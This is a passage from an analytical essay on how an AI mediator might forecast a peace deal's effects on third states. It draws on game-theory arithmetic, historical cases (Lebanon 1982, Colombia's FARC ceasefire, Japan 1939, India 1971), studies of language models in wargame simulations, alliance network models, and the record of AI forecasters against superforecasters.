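Suppose C thinks A will hold back with probability p. If C also holds back, its expected score is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. If C arms, its expected score is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better for C when p is above one half.

If A's scores follow the same pattern, there are two stable outcomes. Either both sides hold back or both arm, depending on what each expects the other to do. A mediator that knew every score in the table would also need to know p. If C's estimate of p fell from 0.55 to 0.45 after an alarming speech in A's parliament, C would switch from holding back to arming.

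The threshold also depends on how vulnerable C is. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. If C would lose its independence by holding back while A arms, the 1 in the table might become −5. C would then hold back only if it were more than 87.5% sure that A would too.

A will also respond to C's response. Jervis warns about leaders who assume that everyone knows their weapons are defensive. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and agreed that no country without aggressive plans had cause to fear it. By that reasoning, a country that objects to the treaty must have aggressive plans. If A's generals think this way, they will treat C's precautions as evidence that C is hostile. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as British governments did in the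 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

To see how much A's reply can matter, suppose A adds 10 units of force near C, and each side then matches a fixed fraction r of the other's latest increase. If r is below 1, the two sides together eventually add 10/(1 − r) units, which is 20 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the build-up never stops. Jervis expects smaller replies when defence has the advantage, because C can then restore its safety by adding less than A did. But the mediator would have to estimate r for two governments that may not have decided how to respond.

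### A chain of probabilities

The mediator can break the prediction into steps and estimate a probability for each, assuming that the previous step has happened:

1. A redeploys troops toward C: 0.6.
2. C reads the redeployment as a threat: 0.5.
3. C's response leads to serious harm, such as a border war: 0.4.

The probability of serious harm by this route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

These figures are judgements, and each could easily be wrong by 0.15. If all three are too high by that much, the product is 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.04. If all three are too low by that much, it is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.27. The highest probability is almost seven times the lowest, even though the individual estimates seemed reasonably close.

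Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the first two figures are too low and the third is too high, the true product may still be close to 0.12. But one misjudgement can push every estimate in the same direction. If A's government is more hostile to C than the mediator thinks, A is more likely to redeploy, C is more likely to feel threatened, and a clash is more likely to turn into a war. Values near the ends of the range are therefore more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

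The third figure deserves the most work because an error of 0.15 there changes the product by 0.045, compared with 0.03 for the same error in the first figure. Unfortunately, the third step is also the furthest in the future and includes A's reply to C.

Even if 0.12 is correct, the mediator would have to subtract the risk without a deal to find the deal's effect, because A might have moved troops toward C anyway. If the probability of that move without a deal is 0.2 and the later steps are as likely as they are with one, the risk without a deal is 0.04, so the deal adds 0.08. The mediator would then have to subtract any reduction in the risk that a war between A and B spreads to C, and add the risk from other routes to harm, such as A simply attacking C with the troops that the deal has freed.

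### Egypt, Israel and Lebanon

Some people think this last route helps explain the Lebanon war of 1982. In March 1979, after several wars, Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty that required Israel to leave the Sinai peninsula and Egypt to limit its forces there. Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982 and invaded Lebanon six weeks later. It fought the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and Syrian troops there and besieged Beirut. The war killed thousands of people, many of them civilians.

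The treaty arguably contributed to the invasion by making it less risky for Israel. Egypt had the most powerful Arab army, and in 1973 it and Syria had attacked Israel from two sides at once. With Egypt at peace and few Egyptian troops in Sinai, Israel could send a large force north with much less fear of an attack from the south. Syria had also lost its main military partner against Israel.

Israel did have other reasons to invade. The PLO had used southern Lebanon as a base for attacks on Israel, and Israeli leaders hoped for a friendlier government in Beirut. The immediate occasion was the shooting of Israel's ambassador in London by a Palestinian faction hostile to the PLO's leadership. These facts explain why Israel wanted to act, but they don't show that it would have gone as far as Beirut with a hostile Egypt on its southern border.

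Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon in March 1978, a year before the treaty, so it didn't need a treaty to invade. But that operation was much smaller. It also came four months after Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had visited Jerusalem to seek peace, so Israel may already have been less worried about its southern border.

The treaty probably made a large invasion easier, but nobody can say how much less likely the war would have been without it. A full comparison would also have to include the chance that, without the treaty, Egypt and Israel would have fought another war, which could have hurt outsiders too. A mediator in 1979 might have foreseen that Israel would have more troops to spare, but could hardly have foreseen the shooting in London.

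### The FARC ceasefire in Colombia

Researchers have better evidence from Colombia because they could compare many places within one country. In December 2014 the FARC, then the country's largest guerrilla group, declared a permanent ceasefire while it negotiated with the government. Other armed groups were not part of the peace process. *Selective Civilian Targeting* (Prem, Rivera and colleagues, 2022) compared the change in killings of local community leaders in former FARC strongholds with the change elsewhere, assuming that both would have followed similar trends without the ceasefire.

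The study found that the ceasefire led to a surge in killings of social leaders in former FARC strongholds. The killers came from armed groups outside the peace process that wanted to control the areas the FARC no longer defended. An earlier version, *Killing Social Leaders for Territorial Control*, explains that these groups killed leaders to stop residents from organising against them.

Prem and colleagues argue that a peace agreement carries this danger when only some of the armed groups join it and the government fails to establish itself in the areas they leave. The surge was weaker where the state was stronger by some measures, and worse where there had been recent conflicts over land. The earlier version of the paper also found it worse where courts worked poorly and where peasants who had lost their land during the war had begun official claims.

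The study compares some places with others, so it doesn't measure the change across the whole country. If armed groups moved fighters from the comparison areas into the old strongholds, the comparison areas became safer, and the gap between the two overstates the national increase. The study also doesn't show that the peace process led to more deaths overall, because the FARC itself fought less. The Colombian government was also negotiating with rebels, not with another state.

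Even so, something similar could happen when A withdraws from its border with B. If a smuggling gang moves into a town that A's garrison has left, it may kill the people who could organise against it. Those residents are outsiders too, and a mediator that studied only C would miss them. Prem and colleagues link the surge to the ceasefire, not to the final agreement of 2016, so a mediator that examined only the final text would have started too late.

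*Spoilers at the table*, a broader study of attacks on civilians over time, suggests that Colombia was not an exception. It finds about 13% more violence with partial agreements, the most common stage of a peace process, and no stage that was reliably linked to less violence. These associations may not be causal, since negotiators might settle for partial agreements in the conflicts that were already hardest to stop.

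### Statistical forecasts of conflict

Statisticians also forecast violence directly, without analysing each government's fears. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has organised competitions in which research teams submit forecasts before the events. In the first, teams predicted how deaths from armed conflict in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of the entries did better than the average entry. In the 2023/24 competition, teams submitted probability distributions for deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. Unlike a single predicted number, a distribution can express the small chance that a minor conflict turns into a catastrophe.

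Much of the accuracy of conflict forecasts comes from the tendency of wars to continue and of peaceful countries to stay peaceful. A new war in a peaceful country is much harder to predict, partly because such wars are rare. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction. Suppose we count each peaceful country once per year, and 10 out of 1,000 cases turn into war. A model that warns of 8 of those wars and gives false alarms in a tenth of the other 990 cases produces 107 warnings, of which 99 are false. A model that always predicts peace would be right 99% of the time, but it would be useless to C because it would never warn of a war.

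The mediator's problem is harder if C is at peace. The mediator must also estimate how much an unsigned deal between two of C's neighbours would change the risk, which these models don't normally do. A general forecast for C can serve as a base rate and stop the mediator from treating every troop movement as the start of a war.

### Language models in the role of C

An AI mediator could instead describe the deal to a language model, tell it to act as C's government, and see what it chooses. The mediator could repeat this thousands of times at little cost, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the results would depend heavily on which model it used.

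Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play a repeated security dilemma. In each period every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Unlike in the Stag Hunt, the best outcome for a player was to attack while the others did nothing. Every game used copies of a single model, and Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
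|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |

Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Chupilkin reports that changes to the game nonetheless affected the models in the same direction, except that messages could not reduce Sonnet's wars in the two-player games of unknown length, because it had none there even without messages. This similarity might encourage a mediator, which would compare C's behaviour with and without the deal, but well-known theories predict the same patterns, and the models may have learned those theories from their training data. Chupilkin does not claim that the results describe how states behave.

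In a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) posed 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model received every prompt five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

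The name of the country mattered too. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when the country was North Korea and about 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect real differences in policy. But an earlier comparison of seven models, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), seems to point the other way. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models in that comparison were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results may be right, but a mediator would still have to know which study's questions are more like its own.

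None of this shows how closely the models match people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with business students in four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Groups of students each played a country or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from short menus. The models received the same background material and menus. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model chose the same action as the students:

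| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly did better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. The set-up may explain some of the drop. The students discussed the first round's results before making their second choices, while the models, according to the prompt that Solopova and colleagues print, had to answer for both rounds at once.

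Business students are also a poor substitute for a cabinet. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This is a better standard, but a model could reproduce how often governments threaten, fight or negotiate and still be wrong about what C will do next.

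Models can also share a blind spot, which averaging their predictions won't correct. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their options included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Real governments sometimes give way, and a weak C might well offer A a concession instead of arming. A mediator that relied on these models would never predict that response.

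Payne's models also had to predict each other's moves, as the mediator has to predict C's. They were often fairly accurate, but some of their worst errors came when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline. Its opponents had noted its earlier restraint and predicted that it would continue. The deal between A and B could change C's situation just as abruptly, and C's past conduct would then be a poor guide to its response.

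Another problem with using the nuclear benchmark this way is that it required models to recommend actions, not predict them. When asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, the models almost always advised against it. That may be good advice, but several states have built such weapons anyway. A mediator should ask what C's government will do, though even then the answer may describe what C ought to do.

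For these reasons, the share of simulated runs in which C feels threatened isn't the probability that the real C will feel threatened. Suppose one model playing C treats A's redeployment as a threat in 20% of runs and another does so in 70%. The risk of serious harm is then about 0.05 if the first figure is used in the second step of the chain, and about 0.17 if the second is used. Running either model another thousand times would reduce the sampling error in its percentage, but wouldn't make it a better estimate of how the real C will respond.

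The simulations are more useful for finding responses that the mediator hadn't considered. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with an extra option, "None of the above". In the arms-control scenarios, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and every time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A simulated C might likewise offer to keep its reservists at home if A keeps its tanks 100 kilometres from the border. The mediator could then ask the real C whether it would accept this arrangement, and A whether it would agree to the limit.

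## Predicting changes in alliances

C can look for allies against A, and every other state that the deal unsettles can look for allies too. To predict what C will do, the mediator also has to predict what C's present and possible allies will do.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argues that allies have to balance the fear of abandonment against the fear of entrapment. An ally abandons its partner by leaving the alliance or failing to help when war comes, and entraps its partner by dragging it into a war over something the partner doesn't care about. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. If C promises B its full support, B has less reason to desert C, but B may become bolder toward A and start a war that C then has to join. If C keeps its promise vague, it has more bargaining power over B, but B may look for a more reliable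 ally.

These fears also limit what a state can offer its enemies. Before 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, realised that the tightening ties between Britain, France and Russia were provoking Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

Suppose B and C have promised to defend each other against A, and B now makes peace with A. C has less reason to fear that B will drag it into a war, but more reason to fear that B won't help if A attacks. B also has a reason to weaken its promise, because a war between A and C would pull it back into a conflict it has just settled. Any sign that B is doing so will confirm C's suspicions. A's allies have the same problem if they were counting on A's help against B.

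C's overall risk of war may not change. Suppose that without the deal, there is a 10% chance of war between A and B next year, and half of such wars would draw C in. There is also a 2% chance that A attacks C directly, even though A expects B to help C. C's total risk is about 7%. With the deal, the chance of war between A and B falls to 2%, but the chance of a direct attack on C rises to 6% because A no longer expects B to step in. C's total risk is still about 7%, but C would now probably fight alone, whereas before it would probably have had B on its side.

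The mediator can't predict separately whether C will turn to D, raise more troops or make its own peace with A. If D agrees to protect C, C needs fewer new troops, and if D refuses, C may have to give in to A. D's answer will depend on its own allies and enemies.

### 35 trillion patterns

Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair is either allied or not, the number of possible patterns is 2 raised to the number of pairs:

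| States | Pairs | Possible patterns of alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion |

State C's chance of an alliance with D depends on whether D is already allied with A. If each pair decided independently, the mediator could estimate a probability for each of the 45 pairs among ten states and multiply them to find the probability of any pattern of alliances. Cranmer, Desmarais and Menninga (2012), in *Complex Dependencies in the Alliance Network*, argue that this dependence rules out ordinary regression, which treats the pairs as independent after accounting for their measured characteristics. They propose using an exponential random graph model, which models the whole network, instead.

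The model gives each possible pattern N a probability

P(N) = exp(θ · h(N)) / c

Here h(N) is a list of features of the pattern, such as the number of alliances and the number of triangles (groups of three states all allied with one another). The weights θ determine how much each feature raises or lowers the probability. The number c is the sum of exp(θ · h) over all possible patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

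Suppose there are only three parties, B, C and D, and that each alliance has a weight of −1, because alliances are burdensome, while a triangle of alliances has a weight of 2. If B is allied with at most one of the others, the chance that C and D are allied is 27%. If B is allied with both, an alliance between C and D would complete a triangle, and the chance is 73%. So if B is allied with both and then drops its alliance with C, the model predicts that C and D are less likely to be allied, even though nothing else has changed. A mediator that studied each pair separately would miss this effect.

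The constant c is hard to compute because it is a sum with one term for every possible pattern of alliances. For ten states, a computer would have to add up 35 trillion terms every time it tried a new set of weights. For 164 countries, the number of patterns has more than 4,000 digits, so researchers use approximations.

### What makes some patterns more likely

Most of these patterns are extremely unlikely, many because they include alliances between distant countries, such as Bolivia and Mongolia. When *Stochastic Block Smooth Graphon Model* (2022) divided the world's strong military alliances into seven groups, almost every group consisted entirely of neighbouring countries.

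Existing alliances are even more useful to a forecaster. *Temporal Exponential Random Graph Models with btergm* (Leifeld, Cranmer and Desmarais, 2018) demonstrates the btergm software on defence alliances among 164 countries from 1981 to 2000. The first model treated each year as independent of the others. In it, powerful countries were more likely to have alliances, and, oddly, so were pairs of countries in a military dispute with each other. The second model also took account of who had been allied the year before. It fitted the data much better, and power and disputes no longer had a clear effect. It estimated that a shared border multiplies the odds of an alliance by about 5, while having been allied the year before multiplies them by about 27,000.

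Shared enemies are a weaker guide to alliances than one might expect, although the theory that states ally against common threats is probably the oldest in the field. Box-Steffensmeier, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Substantive implications of unobserved heterogeneity*, tested it on the defence pacts of 1985. In a standard network model, a common enemy made an alliance slightly more likely. When they allowed for unmeasured differences in how inclined countries are to form alliances, the effect of a common enemy shrank further towards zero and became more uncertain, while the tendency to form triangles remained. The revised model also predicted more accurately which countries were allied.

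Threats may still matter. In 1985 most alliances were decades old, and a record of recent disputes might not include the enemies that had prompted them. But a mediator shouldn't assume that C and D will form an alliance just because both fear A.

*Profile least squares estimation in networks with covariates* (2024) found that trade and shared democracy helped explain the alliances of 1995, but the measured factors left much of the pattern unexplained in both 1995 and 2010.

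### Why "no change" is a hard forecast to beat

Last year's alliances strongly predict this year's, which is a problem for the mediator. A forecaster who always predicts no change has the same flaw as a model that always predicts peace. If one of the 45 pairs among ten states changes, the forecaster is right about the other 44 but misses the change the mediator needs to foresee. The forecaster also expects the same alliances with or without the deal, and so predicts that no deal will affect them.

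Computer scientists have studied this problem in other kinds of networks. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022) introduced EdgeBank, a program that stores past ties and predicts that they will recur. It competed well with much more elaborate methods, although it can't predict new ties. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) tested EdgeBank on networks built from news stories, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect predictions get 1. For one story, EdgeBank scored 0.781 when the test included old ties and 0.640 when it included only new ones. A simple rule that well-connected members will gain more connections scored 0.654 on the first test and 0.785 on the second.

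These figures come from news networks, not alliances, so a mediator can't use them to judge how well either method would predict C's next ally. But they do show that a test has to score new ties separately. Most published tests of alliance models don't do this. Leifeld and colleagues switched from alliances to friendships in a Dutch school class when they demonstrated how to predict a period that wasn't used to fit the model.

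A model can also predict the general shape of a network but be wrong about which members have ties. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model* (2015) points out that a model may predict the number of triangles accurately while doing no better than chance at predicting which pairs have ties. C needs to know whether D will protect it, and it can't learn that from the number of triangles in the region. The same paper notes that testing a model on new data makes sense as long as the process that produces the ties isn't expected to change, but peace between two old rivals may well change it. Researchers have methods for finding such breaks in past data, and *Detecting Structural Changes in Longitudinal Network Data* (2018) applies one to the alliances of seven major powers between 1816 and 1938, but methods of this kind need data from after the break.

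Treaties can also hide a realignment. B could keep its treaty with C for years after it stopped intending to fight for C. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) contrasts a record of formal alliances, which changes slowly, with an index that follows diplomatic cooperation. CNA, an American research organisation, has tried to forecast the strength of relationships as well as their existence. CNA's *The Future of US Alliances and Partnerships* describes a model that predicts American alignments up to five years ahead. The model's predictions correlate with scores from an earlier index, presumably in part because close allies usually stay close.

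In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), GPT-4 played the countries involved in the First World War, and in every run Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Serbia with Russia. GPT-4 had almost certainly learned about these alliances in training, so the result is weak evidence that it could predict new ones. Testing a language model on a realignment that happened after its training ended would be more informative.

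Research on why alliances end may be more useful to the mediator than research on who is allied. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989. About 34% ended because a member broke them, and 25% because the members replaced them with a new agreement. Alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power or political system had changed since the signing, when the outside threat had declined, or when a member had found a new ally. The deal between A and B reduces the threat to B and may start a partnership between them. Both are reasons to put the chance that B abandons C above the base rate.

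The base rate depends on the period. According to Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, alliances formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than 10 years on average, while America's post-war alliances have lasted more than 40. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be more than 10% a year for the first group and less than 2.5% for the second. A mediator would have to decide which group the alliance between B and C resembles.

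### Japan after the German–Soviet pact

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol divided much of Eastern Europe between them, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later. The pact also affected Japan, which had been Germany's partner against the Soviet Union since 1936. In a secret agreement that year, Germany and Japan had each promised to get the other's consent before making any political treaty with Moscow that went against the spirit of their partnership. When Germany signed anyway, Japanese troops were fighting a Soviet offensive at Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia.

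In Snyder's terms, Germany had abandoned Japan. Prime Minister Hiranuma Kiichirō and his cabinet resigned on 28 August. Japan agreed to a ceasefire with the Soviet Union in mid-September, and in April 1941 the two countries signed a neutrality pact.

A mediator that had seen the draft and knew about the 1936 agreement could have predicted that Japan would feel betrayed and that its cabinet, whose ministers had spent months arguing over whether to accept a closer military alliance with Germany, would be in trouble. It could also reasonably have guessed that Japan would make a truce with Moscow, since Japan was already fighting a long war in China and could no longer hope for German help against the Soviet Union.

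The neutrality pact would have been much harder to predict. It came almost 20 months later, after Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands and left their colonies in South-East Asia exposed. This gave Japan's leaders a strong reason to expand southwards, so they wanted a quiet northern border. A forecaster who predicted in August 1939 that Japan would turn away from Germany would have looked right for about a year, until Japan signed a military alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940.

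It is also unclear how much of this the pact caused. The Soviet offensive at Nomonhan began three days before the signing and ended in a heavy Japanese defeat, which might have led to a ceasefire anyway. The cabinet's fall is easier to attribute to the pact because it came within days, and Hiranuma blamed the confusing new situation in Europe. But the cabinet was already so divided that it might have fallen soon anyway.

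### India after the US–China opening

On 15 July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China, and that his adviser Henry Kissinger had just been there in secret. On 9 August, 25 days later, India and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of friendship that required them to consult at once if either was attacked or threatened. The timing suggests that the announcement caused the treaty, but does not prove it.

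India had reason to be alarmed. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, despite receiving American military aid during the fighting. China was now friendly with Pakistan, India's main enemy. By Indian accounts, Kissinger told India's ambassador soon after the announcement that India could not count on American help if China intervened in a war between India and Pakistan.

But India and the Soviet Union had been discussing a treaty since 1969. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had held back, partly because she lacked a majority in parliament until she won the election of March 1971. Later that month Pakistan's army began a violent crackdown in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and millions of refugees fled to India. By June, before anyone in Delhi knew of Kissinger's trip, India and the Soviet Union were again discussing closer security ties. India was already preparing for a possible war with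 Pakistan and wanted protection against China.

Suppose a treaty by the end of the year was 70% likely in early July, and the announcement raised that to 90%. The opening would then have added 20 percentage points, even though the treaty followed within weeks. These figures are illustrative, but the history is consistent with the opening having a modest effect on whether India signed and a larger effect on when it signed.

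A mediator that knew about the treaty talks could have foreseen that India might sign soon. One that relied on public sources would probably have underestimated the chance, because the governments had kept the details secret. Either would have found it hard to predict that India would stay outside the Soviet bloc after signing, or that China would keep its troops out of the war between India and Pakistan that December.

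Other outsiders responded differently to the same opening. Japan, an American ally that had received almost no warning, established diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did. Taiwan had no comparable option. It depended on American protection, and in October 1971 it lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing.

Even if the opening only brought India's treaty with the Soviet Union forward by a few months, the timing may have mattered. The treaty was in force when the December war began, and it may have helped to deter China from intervening, although Chinese leaders had other reasons to stay out. Pakistan lost the war and its eastern province, where more than half its people lived. Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, had carried messages between Washington and Beijing and helped to conceal Kissinger's journey. If the opening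 did hasten the treaty, Pakistan had helped India, its main enemy, gain Soviet protection.

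## How accurate AI forecasters are

So far, the mediator's probabilities have been guesses, such as a 60% chance that A moves troops toward C. AI systems now produce probabilities like this for thousands of questions about politics, economics and war, and researchers have scored many of these forecasts against what happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of the events it gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen.

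The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. For each forecast it is (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The overall score is the average, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries go to war in a year:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for all 100 countries | 0.09 |
| 50% for 20 countries, including the 10 that go to war, and 0% for the other 80 | 0.05 |

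Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is much more useful because it separates the countries in danger from the rest. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that shows this:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, and both forecasters have a penalty of zero. Resolution is the credit for telling risky cases from safe ones, and the first forecaster gets zero while the second gets 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is 0.09 here. If only one country in 100 went to war, uncertainty would be about 0.01, and a forecaster that couldn't tell risky countries from safe ones could still get an excellent score. A mediator therefore can't judge a system by its Brier score without knowing what questions the system answered.

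### How a forecasting system works

Suppose the mediator wants to know whether C will call up reservists within six months. A system from the company Cassi AI is among the most accurate available. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, it handles a question roughly as follows:

1. It generates sub-questions. Here these might include how C reacted to past troop movements and whether its parliament has to approve a call-up.
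2. It writes search queries, retrieves up-to-date material, and drops whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models make forecasts from what remains.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Simpler systems also work fairly well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs bots that search the internet and then follow a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Each bot makes five forecasts and combines them.

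Combining forecasts helps because some of the errors cancel, but only if the individual forecasts are good. In the website's summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots did far better than a team of all 274 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

These systems are also cheap and fast. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reports that a forecast from top human forecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A mediator could afford a new set of forecasts every time A and B changed a clause.

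### Results against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks it releases 500 questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The rest are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One market question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by a certain date.

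*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, beat the best language model of the time (p < 0.001). About a year later, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected, by extending the trend, that AI would catch up in November 2026.

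The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably already matched superforecasters. When Cassi's system was tested for a difference from the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often differ by at least that much by chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, since a test with too little data can miss a real difference. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

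Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI entry had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up numbers and base rates. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions only, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. But early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more answers came in.

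Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters forecast once, largely alone, although earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals. Newer AI systems also answered different questions from the humans, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December.

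Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site picked for their records, answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, while the bots can't see any of them. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

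so a negative average means that the professionals did better:

| Tournament | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the bots would score −20 for having given it 49%, and −0.26 for having given it 59.8%. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant (p = 0.247 in spring and 0.935 in summer). Individual professionals may still have an edge over individual bots. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

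In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, competing against hundreds of entrants, many of them human. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and having many bots in the field made it more likely that one would win partly by luck. Even so, three of the top five places are hard to dismiss. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

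### How much the market price helps

ForecastBench gives tournament entrants a market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can therefore do well on market questions just by copying that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did this. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, uses the institute's published data to work out how much this matters. ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, into an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August 2026 the figures for market questions were:

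| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which have no search tools, had almost no useful information about these questions until they received the price. Their forecasts would then have been more accurate if they had copied the price instead of adjusting it.

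In the fairer of two comparisons in Dominus's post, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying the price in their prompt. The post's headline result, that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they received, probably overstates how poorly they did. Dominus says that test compared each entry with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was about ten days newer than the price in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. An entry that copied the older price exactly would therefore tend to fail.

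The institute's 2024 paper predates most of the entries, so it can't confirm these counts, but it supports the general point. Karger and colleagues found that the models of the time forecast only about as well as ordinary members of the public, even when given news articles and the crowd's forecasts.

The same analysis is more favourable to the best forecasters. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, did better than even the newer price (p = 0.017), as did Cassi's system (p = 0.004). Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out. But people singled out Cassi's system for its high score on this leaderboard, so its low p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

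The institute told Dominus, who had questioned the scoring, that the price on the due date is the right standard for tournament entrants because they may use search and other tools. Dominus accepts that the institute had already disclosed the effect of showing prices and objects mainly to how other people use the scores.

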